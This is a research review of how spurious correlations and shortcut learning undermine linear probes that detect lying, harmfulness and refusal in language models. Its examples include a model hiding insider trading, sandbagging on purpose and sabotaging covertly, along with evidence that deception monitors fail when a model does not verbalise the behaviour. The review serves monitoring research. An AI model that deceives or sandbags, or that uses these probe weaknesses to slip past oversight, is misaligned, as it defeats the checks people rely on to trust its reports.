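# What research on spurious correlations offers for isolating honesty, harm and refusal features in language models

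## Spurious features and the search for a clean honesty feature

A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Often the examples with a given label also share a property that isn't part of what the label means, and the classifier comes to rely on it. Machine-learning researchers call this property a spurious feature: it goes with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The property the classifier is meant to follow is the target feature. Since 2019, researchers have studied, often using photographs, when training can stop a classifier from relying on spurious features, and have proved that sometimes it cannot. Safety researchers face the same problem inside language models. They want to tell from a model's internal computation whether it is lying, whether it represents a request as harmful, or whether it is about to refuse. For each of these they need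 a clean feature, meaning a measurement that tracks the target feature and not the properties that usually accompany it.

Lie detection is a well-documented case. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. In tests, it almost perfectly separated honest replies from deceptive ones in which the model hid insider trading or underperformed on purpose. But it also flagged some entirely honest replies as deceptive, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

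### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input without changing the language model.

Most probes are linear. Write h for an activation vector. The probe holds one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and computes the score

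s = w · h + b,

where b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score tells how far along that direction h lies. Logistic regression, the usual way to find w, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible.

A cruder method, which needs no fitting, takes the difference between the average activations over deceptive examples and over honest examples. This difference-of-means direction can be computed from very little data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier probe that is a single subtraction between the activations for "yes" and "no" in reply to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI.

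The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the pair the wrong way round. Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe at 0.05 still carries the information. Its score tracks something closely related to the target, but in the opposite direction.

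A working monitor needs a threshold, which AUROC does not require. Once the threshold is set, recall (the share of deceptive replies above it) and the false positive rate (the share of honest replies above it) also matter.

### What the deception probe learned from

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried two training sets. One contained replies to simple role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The other used contrasting instructions. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the experimenter gives the model the same plain factual statement twice, each time as the model's own reply. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "a deceptive" in place of "an honest". The experimenter then trains a logistic regression on the activations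 at every token of the reply except the last five to predict which instruction came before.

Leaving out the last five tokens prevents the probe from relying on whether the statement is true, because a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false. The probe has to use whatever the instruction changed in the model's state. Natarajan and colleagues take that change to be an intention to deceive, which is a reasonable guess. But the label records only the instruction. The model did not write the statement, and it has not yet asserted a falsehood in the tokens that the probe reads.

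The test sets were much closer to what a monitor would face. Yoo and Skapars (2026) reuse several of them and describe the scenarios in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. In one, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information. In a follow-up, having hidden this, it must confirm that it used none. In the sandbagging set, the model is told to deliberately do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others.

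Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their evaluation sets. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies. The probe transferred strikingly well from sentences about whales. However, the 1 percent rate does not measure how often the probe would flag an honest reply in a scene where lying is an option, and a monitor will encounter many such scenes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence.

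Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the instruction-based probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that it raised false alarms. It flagged a good deal of innocent fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer in a role-play where the model is a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew of a software fault before the 737 MAX crashes. On a set of questions where the model is pressured to misstate well-known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. The change of model may account for part of the drop from the original results, but it hardly explains why the probe marked a truthful answer as deceptive. In the Boeing case, the probe seems to have responded to what the role called for rather than to what the model said.

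Probes can still work despite these problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger, mostly non-linear probes on 163,016 transcripts. To address the problem of spurious features, they used equal numbers of true and false replies and controlled for length. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on a benchmark of covert sabotage by AI agents.

### Detecting, erasing and steering

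Researchers want an extracted direction for three purposes, and a direction that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Detecting a behaviour only requires computing w · h and comparing it with a threshold, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. A detector can even rely on a spurious feature, provided that feature stays correlated with the behaviour. For example, if every lie that occurs while a monitor is in use follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction is enough to detect the lies.

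Erasing a feature changes the model's state. The simplest method subtracts from each activation its component along the feature's direction w, giving h − (w · h)w/‖w‖², so that direction no longer carries information. Researchers do this to test whether a behaviour depends on a feature, or to stop a later classifier from using it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for linear directions that distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones, projecting out one direction after another. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A detector needs only one of these directions, but erasing one leaves the rest in place. They counted any direction that predicted the label, so some of the hundred may well encode features that only correlate with deception.

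Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h + αw, to try to make the model behave more or less honestly. This assumes that the model uses the feature as well as containing it, and a probe cannot show that the model uses it. Jayabahu explicitly claims only that the truth remains readable in the activations he studied, not that the model acts on it. Refusal is a more favourable case, as Yoo and Skapars cite earlier work in which a single direction governs whether a model refuses a request. But if w is half honesty and half role-play, steering along it will shift both, and erasing it may damage the model's ability to role-play without removing its ability to lie.

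### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example of a spurious feature comes from animal photographs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can do well by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The example is based on a finding in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) that recognition software found cows in alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them by the sea. A more recent benchmark, *Stranger Things* (2026), also puts cows in unusual scenes, with a toilet, a snowboard or a microwave.

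Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on where the classifier will be used, so the training data alone may not be enough to identify it. Their remedy uses information about how the data was produced. It divides the data into labelled environments, and the relationship between the spurious feature and the label differs from one environment to another. For example, 80 percent of cows might be on grass in photographs from one country and 90 percent in photographs from another. This variation is a clue that grass is not what makes an animal a cow. Ordinary practice discards this information by shuffling all the photographs together.

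Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the classifier with the lowest average error on the pooled training examples. If using grass as a cue lowers that error, ERM does nothing to exclude it.

Another way to divide the data uses the spurious feature directly. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of that feature: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It shows when a classifier has very poor accuracy on a small group, which average accuracy can hide.

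Much of this research uses two artificial datasets. For Waterbirds, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore score 95 percent on average and zero on two of the four combinations of bird type and background. The network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) showed a milder form of this pattern, with 97.3 percent average accuracy on test images and 60.0 percent on the worst group, even though it had classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups.

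Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues, is a harsher test. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit can predict the label at most 75 percent of the time. Then they colour each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label for 80 percent of the images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. Colour is therefore a better predictor than shape in both training environments. ERM reached 87.4 percent accuracy in training but 17.1 percent in the test, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0 percent in the test, which shows that it could learn the shape of the digit but relied on colour when colour was available.

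### Shortcut learning

The problem predates these datasets and has had many names. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) list several in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, including dataset bias, covariate shift, anti-causal learning and the Clever Hans effect, and propose "shortcut learning" as a common term. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

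Some decision rules that fit the training examples fail on fresh examples from the same source. Others, called shortcuts, work on those fresh examples but fail when the source changes. A held-out test set from the same source therefore cannot expose a shortcut, however large the set is.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, so its accuracy falls to chance on test images where position no longer predicts shape. The same thing happened by accident with a pneumonia classifier that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had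 more pneumonia than others. Rats also once appeared to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues note that the training data in the star-and-moon task did not determine which rule the network was meant to learn. Later impossibility theorems formalize this point. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that more data alone would help, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases.

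### From birds to lies

The deception probe fits this vocabulary closely enough to set the two fields side by side.

| | Image benchmarks | Honesty probes |
|---|---|---|
| Target feature | Kind of bird | Whether the model asserts what it believes false |
| Spurious feature | Background | Prompt format or role-play |
| Environment | Source of the photographs | Dataset |
| A rare group | Waterbird on land | True statement under a persona that denies it |
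| Input to the classifier | Pixels | Activations |

The instruction-based training set has a more extreme spurious correlation than Waterbirds. Waterbirds has 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, but the instruction pairs have no "deceptive" example under the honest prompt and no "honest" example under the deceptive one, because the prompt defines the label. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained 2.5 percent. They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect intent, but we would also expect this result from probes that pick up the prompt's particular wording or the role it sets.

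von Klinski and colleagues put the matter to a test that resembles moving the cow to the beach. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant, truthfully, or as a character such as a flat-earther, falsely. Their copy of the instruction-based probe separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.862. But here the prompt gives the label away, since every false answer follows a persona prompt. So they placed both answers, the true and the false, after the same persona prompt. The AUROC fell to 0.438.

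The fall can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because a true answer after a flat-earther prompt is both improbable and disobedient, which reverses several properties that usually accompany honesty. A separate test by the same group points to obedience in particular. The model is told to answer a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round brackets while the wrong one follows the format. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, which means that it mostly scored the obedient false answer as more honest. One may also dispute whether a model playing a character lies at all. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default assistant would say, and a probe for deceptive intent might reasonably classify the flat-earther replies differently, but it is harder to defend the probe's result on the bracket test this way.

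For a difference-of-means direction one can write down how a companion gets in. Suppose that an activation is roughly a sum,

h = y·u + a·v + noise,

where y is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one, a is 1 if the prompt sets up a role and 0 if not, and u and v are the directions in which the model represents the two. If the noise averages out equally on both sides, subtracting the honest mean from the deceptive mean gives

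w = u + δ·v, with δ = P(a = 1 | y = 1) − P(a = 1 | y = 0).

The clean direction is u, and δ measures the contamination. With the Waterbirds proportions, δ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. When the prompt defines the label, δ is 1 and the data can't be used to distinguish u from v. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, where two candidate labels agree on every training example and the probe could be measuring either.

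That calculation holds for any vectors that add up in the assumed way, so a result of this sort should carry over from classifying birds to detecting lies whenever a language model's activations add up like that. Other findings depend on facts about images. Image networks tend to favour texture over shape, and Sagawa and colleagues could build their groups only because someone had already traced the outline of every bird. Nobody can yet separate a lie from its context and place it in another with the same confidence. For each method and theorem from the image literature, we therefore need to ask whether it depends only on the labels and the geometry of the vectors, or on a property of images that a language model's activations may not share.

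## Which feature a classifier learns when several fit the labels

In Colored MNIST, a network gains training accuracy by using colour. Accuracy doesn't explain why a network uses the background in Waterbirds, because the bird alone determines the label and the network could classify every training image correctly without the background. The reason must lie in how training selects among classifiers that make no mistakes on the training data. With probes, there are usually many such classifiers. An activation in a large language model holds thousands of numbers, and when there are fewer training examples than that, some linear probe will almost always fit the labels perfectly, whatever they are.

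### How a wider margin tilts a probe

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The signed distance of an example from the boundary, where the probe's score is zero, is

y(w · h + b)/‖w‖.

A classifier's margin is the smallest distance from any training example to the decision boundary, and the examples at that distance are its margin points. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes and nothing penalises large weights, long training of a logistic regression turns its weight vector w towards the direction with the largest margin, even though logistic regression does not explicitly maximise the margin.

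Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, use this fact to prove that a clean probe can lose to a contaminated one even in conditions chosen to favour the clean one. Their Lemma 3.1 makes three assumptions:

- The activations are fixed, centred on zero and neatly divided into two blocks of coordinates, h = [h_t, h_s]. The first block carries the target feature and the second carries something else.
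- The target block is enough by itself. Some direction in it puts every training example on the correct side.
- At the margin points of the best probe that uses only h_t, the block h_s separates the labels too.

The lemma then states that the max-margin probe has the form w_t · h_t + w_s · h_s with w_s ≠ 0. The probe therefore gives weight to the spurious block even though this does not improve its accuracy.

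A two-dimensional example shows why. The first coordinate is the target feature, the second is the spurious one, and the margin points are (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. The clean direction (1, 0) leaves both points at distance 1 from the boundary, while the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 leaves them at distance 2/√2, or about 1.41. Both probes classify these points perfectly, but max-margin training picks the diagonal because its margin is larger. The diagonal probe then misclassifies a new example at (1, −2), where the target feature is present and the spurious one is strongly absent.

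The general proof tilts the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the spurious block while keeping the length of w fixed. A margin point that scored 1 before the tilt now scores cos θ + ‖w‖β sin θ, where β > 0 measures how strongly the spurious block agrees with the label at that point. The cosine term lowers the score by about θ²/2 and the sine term raises it by about ‖w‖βθ, so the score increases overall when θ is small enough. All the other examples already scored above 1, and a small tilt keeps them there.

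The third assumption concerns only the margin points, so some counterexamples don't change the direction the classifier learns. A positive example at (3, −1) breaks the correlation, but the diagonal still has a margin of 1.41 and remains the best direction. A positive example at (1, −1) instead would score zero on the diagonal, making the clean direction the best one again. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the target feature is a single number, the max-margin probe uses the spurious block only if that block separates the labels at the margin points. This suggests that adding blatant lies told outside any role-play might do little to reduce an honesty probe's reliance on role-play, whereas adding borderline ones could reduce it a lot.

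The lemma generalises a result in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), which traces such failures to the geometric and statistical skews that a spurious correlation causes in the data. When the target feature fully predicts the label and neither skew is present, the linear classifiers studied there do not rely on spurious features.

Real probes rarely meet the lemma's conditions exactly. Activations do not come divided into blocks, and researchers often penalise large weights or stop training early. The lemma also doesn't give the size of w_s, which could be negligible. But even slight contamination can be a problem when someone uses the probe to change the activations. Kumar and colleagues prove that erasing a concept with a contaminated probe damages other features.

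### When the spurious feature gets most of the weight

The size of the tilt depends on how large the spurious feature is in the input. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an example with 300 coordinates. One equals the label, another is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 examples, and it classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy was below 40 percent on test data where the large coordinate agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time, although using only the coordinate that equals the label would have given 100 percent.

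The model used the large shortcut coordinate to classify the nine-tenths of the training set where it worked, and fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise. Because the shortcut coordinate is so large, a small weight on it produces a big score, and max-margin training favours small weights. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more to the score than the target feature does when there are few enough exceptions, enough noise coordinates and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, a case where practitioners would not usually worry about it.

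To fix this, they make all the margins equal instead of making the smallest one large. In the same example, with more training examples than coordinates, only the target feature can give every example an equal margin, because the shortcut raises the score of most examples and lowers it for the exceptions. They therefore use training losses that penalise margins that are too large as well as those that are too small. These losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks without any labels for the shortcut.

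Margins are not the whole explanation, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on clustered data with squared error, where the majority clusters share the spurious feature. Such a network learns the directions of the larger clusters first. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

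π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its mean and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take means of length 1, a majority cluster with 47.5 percent of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5 percent. With a variance of 0.5 the weights are about 0.49 and 0.05. With a variance of 0.001 they are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. So it is the spread within the clusters that lets the majority dominate, and Lim and colleagues show that this can persist when training controls the margins.

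*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can pick it up from the input. A network may rely on the less predictive of two features because it is easier to extract.

All of these results involve data in which some examples break the spurious correlation. The contrasting instructions used to train honesty probes produce data with no such exceptions. Equal margins don't help in that case either, because a spurious feature that agrees with every label can produce them just as the target feature can.

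### A contest between 37 text features

In an August 2026 study, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured which feature a classifier learns when several fit the labels. They used 37 features that a passage of text can have or lack. Some are superficial, such as being in capital letters or containing a planted word. Others concern style, structure or content, including lying, harmful advice, refusal, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and the writer referring to itself as an AI.

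A typical contest pairs language with code. The training set contains only Spanish code and English prose, so either feature predicts every label. The classifier is then tested on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it follows, and in this case it followed language. The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They ran each pair in both orientations, so they also trained a classifier to separate English code from Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features.

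They trained two main kinds of classifier on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. One was a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage. The other was the model itself, fine-tuned (trained further) to answer X or Y when asked for the passage's category. They scored each contest between features A and B by D(A, B), the average log-odds in favour of A's answer over B's on the two test combinations. D is measured in nats, and 5 nats correspond to odds of about 150 to 1.

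It turned out that one number per feature, its strength s, is nearly enough to predict every outcome:

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game in the same way. To test the model, the researchers fitted the strengths on all pairs but one and used them to predict the remaining pair.

| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained in held-out pairs (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
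| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triplets where A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with strengths in four other models | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |

For the probe, this follows from the sum of vectors used earlier to describe contamination. If the target feature adds u to an activation and the spurious feature adds v, a difference-of-means probe trained on perfectly correlated data points along u + v. A test passage with the target feature and without its companion lies at (u − v)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score relative to that midpoint is

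(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2.

The cross terms cancel, so the sign depends only on which vector is longer. A probe trained on two inseparable features therefore follows the one that moves the activations more, even if the experimenter meant to capture the other. The measurements roughly match this prediction, since a feature's strength for the probe closely tracked the size of its average effect on the activations, even for unusual features such as a planted random string.

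Fine-tuning is less predictable than probing. Feature strengths under fine-tuning have a rank correlation of only 0.63 with those under the probe, and short planted triggers are much stronger than their effect on the averaged activations would predict. How the features are paired can also matter. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the labels separated confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40 percent of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

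### Why lying loses

The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits), both of which affect the whole text. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and AI self-reference were among the weakest. In one contest, a classifier labelled a passage by its flat tone, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false, including the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides.

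Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom at every layer. Harmfulness and refusal shifted more in the middle layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, fine-tuning strengthened harmfulness considerably and the other safety features to a lesser extent, while the probe changed less.

The researchers tried several ways of helping the weaker feature to win:

- They named it. An instruction such as "classify the passage by how many specific figures it uses" moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in a large majority of cases, and in the 27-billion-parameter model it worked even for lying. It hardly moved the probe, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected the activations of every token in it. Apparently the instruction changed how the model answered much more than how it represented the text.
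- They exaggerated it, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie. This moved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 nats on average and the probe by 0.22. Only one of the 663 probe contests changed its winner.
- They added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69 percent of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. When the researchers added smaller numbers of counterexamples, the count mattered and the proportion did not.

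The last result suggests that balanced data may not repair an honesty probe, even though it works well on images.

The study counts a passage as deceptive if it asserts a clearly false claim, but a lie detector needs to recognise when a model is itself deceiving someone. Another model wrote the passages. Qwen only read them, and with 1.7 billion parameters it may not have known that some of the claims were false. The state of a model that is itself deceiving someone could be more or less prominent than the property tested here. Averaging over the whole passage also favours features that mark every token, and a lie may occupy only a few.

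The researchers designed the experiments and wrote them up, but an automated AI system did most of the rest, and no one reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote the report thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and gave the overall story around an 80 percent chance of being right. The main worry was the pipeline that generated the passages. The researchers matched passage lengths in the test combinations but not in training, although length alone predicted the winner only 53 percent of the time. The ranking for probes is the best supported part, since it was almost identical in models from three families and the vector argument gives a reason to expect it.

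### Probes that read the words

If the strongest features are those visible throughout the text, a probe for a hidden behaviour may well be responding to text that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The researchers removed the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or reasoning in which the model mentioned it. This lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault for study, to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

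An AUROC of 0.51 has two possible explanations. The model organism may not represent its sandbagging in a form that a linear probe can read, or it may represent it along a direction that the probe never learned because the telltale text was easier to use. Better training data could fix only the second problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes catch deception that the model does not verbalise, which is evidence against the first explanation.

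Probes for malicious requests seem to have a similar weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no usable information should score about 0.5, so the edited prompts must still have differed in some systematic way. The experiment therefore shows that the probe depended on vocabulary, but not that the activations contained nothing else.

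*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a more moderate estimate. Probes for harmful requests clearly beat a classifier that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

A probe can learn a prompt's format instead of the intended feature, just as it can learn the prompt's vocabulary. Several researchers have claimed that language models represent whether they are being tested, because probes can tell benchmark questions from ordinary use. But benchmark questions also differ from ordinary use in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varies format separately from whether the prompt is a test, in a two-by-two design much like the Redwood contests, and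 finds that the probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format.

### Measuring how far two directions overlap

A shortcut that a probe can read from the activations need not affect the classifier much. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a simple measure of when it does. At each layer, one probe learns the intended label and gives a direction w_c, and another learns the shortcut and gives w_s. The measure, which Singh calls CDRE, is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

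CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖‖w_s‖).

It is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. If the label and the shortcut were correlated in the data for the two probes, the directions would overlap regardless of what the model had learned. Singh therefore used a balanced set, but it had only 100 examples in the sentiment experiments, which is few for estimating a direction with over a thousand coordinates.

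Singh fine-tuned two models of about a billion parameters to judge whether film reviews were positive. In one version, 99 percent of the training examples had negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2 to 49.0 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and from 91.8 to 60.2 percent for Gemma 3 1B. In another version, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes could detect this prefix almost perfectly from the activations, yet accuracy fell less, and Gemma's was still 84.2 percent. In later runs with more training data, the final overlap was 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals but below 0.01 for the prefix.

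So the overlap distinguishes the more harmful shortcut from the milder one, which the accuracy of a shortcut probe would not do. But it is a weaker guide than Singh suggests, because a shortcut with a low overlap can still be harmful. In those later runs, Llama lost 14 percentage points when the prefix disappeared, despite an overlap of 0.007. It lost 15 points with a third shortcut, based on how many words two sentences share.

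Singh also trained models with a penalty on the overlap. The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped, which is odd enough that someone should replicate the result before relying on it. The overlap measure would be easy to try on honesty probes, for example by comparing a direction for lying with one for role-play. But it requires labels for the shortcut, so it can only check for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

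## Why labels alone cannot say which feature is meant

Singh's overlap measure only works once someone has named the shortcut. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no algorithm can, in general, use labelled examples alone to work out which of the features that predict the label are spurious. Their theorem concerns data pooled from several environments, with no record of which environment each example came from.

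### Two histories behind the same data

Lin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two yes-or-no features, the shape and colour of a digit, and their numbers can also be used for an example about honesty. Here one feature is that the model's statement is false, and the other is that the prompt asks for a lie. Falsity is only a stand-in for deception, since a model can believe a falsehood. A researcher pools equal numbers of transcripts from two sources, and half of the pooled transcripts are labelled "deceptive". A feature agrees with the label if it is present in a transcript labelled deceptive or absent from one labelled honest. Falsity agrees with the label in 75 percent of the transcripts, and the request for a lie agrees in 85 percent.

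Here are two ways in which such data could have come about:

- **The falsity history.** Annotators labelled each transcript by whether the statement was false, and got 25 percent wrong. The request for a lie is a companion of the label. It agrees with it in 80 percent of the transcripts from one source and 90 percent from the other.
- **The request history.** The label records whether the prompt asked for a lie, with 15 percent errors. Falsity is now the companion, and it agrees with the label in 80 percent of the transcripts from one source and 70 percent from the other.

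Multiplying these rates gives the share of each kind of transcript. For example, both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the transcripts in the first source of the falsity history.

| | Both agree | Only falsity agrees | Only the request agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity history, source 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Falsity history, source 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
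| Request history, source 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Request history, source 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Either history, pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

An algorithm that receives only the pooled transcripts can use only the last row, which is the same for both histories, so it must produce the same probe in both cases. Suppose a monitor is later used on a model that lies without being asked to. A probe that follows the request will miss the lie, which is a failure if the falsity history is the real one and correct behaviour if the request history is. Collecting more transcripts from the same sources would only give more precise estimates of the same four shares.

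The two features disagree in 32.5 percent of the transcripts, so there are enough counterexamples, but each one looks exactly like a labelling error. When only the request agrees with the label, the annotator made a mistake under the falsity history, whereas under the request history the transcript is evidence that falsity is unreliable. Someone who knew how often the annotators erred could tell the histories apart, but that error rate would have to come from outside the data.

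Knowing which source each example came from would also show which feature is meant. In the falsity history, only falsity agrees with the label at the same rate in both sources, while in the request history, only the request does. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for this kind of stability.

The general theorem states that for any such pooled data there is another process that produces the same distribution and in which some of the old spurious features count as invariant, meaning that they keep the same relationship to the label everywhere. To prove it, Lin and colleagues reverse the order in which the variables arise. Write v for the invariant feature, s for the spurious one and y for the label. The real process draws v, then y given v, then s. The rival process draws s from its overall distribution, then y from P(y | s), then v from P(v | y, s). By the chain rule of probability,

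P(s) · P(y | s) · P(v | y, s) = P(v, s, y),

which is the original distribution. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them. The argument rests on little more than the fact that one can factorise a joint distribution in any order. Lin and colleagues compare it to similar results in causal discovery, where data on its own often fails to show which of two variables is the cause.

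### When shape and colour trade places

Colored MNIST has the same proportions as the falsity history, with shape in place of falsity and colour in place of the request. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, with the proportions of the request history, so that the label follows colour. In MCOLOR's test set, shape agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time.

They were particularly interested in methods that guess the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, had proposed one, known as EIIL, which works in three steps:

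1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the reference model.
2. Sort the training examples into two environments so that the reference model's output relates to the label as differently as possible in the two.
3. Train a new classifier that relies only on what is stable across these guessed environments.

If the reference model uses only colour, the second step puts the images whose colour agrees with the label into one environment and the rest into the other. Colour then predicts opposite labels in the two environments, so the third step discards it.

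The table shows test accuracy in percent. The learning-from-failures method gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong.

| Method | Given the environments? | Colored MNIST (shape is meant) | MCOLOR (colour is meant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM shown only the intended feature | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

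Only IRM, which had the real environments, did well on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. EIIL, without them, did slightly better than IRM on Colored MNIST but poorly on MCOLOR, where it again discarded colour, although colour was the right feature to use. Ordinary training followed colour on both datasets, so it failed on Colored MNIST and succeeded on MCOLOR.

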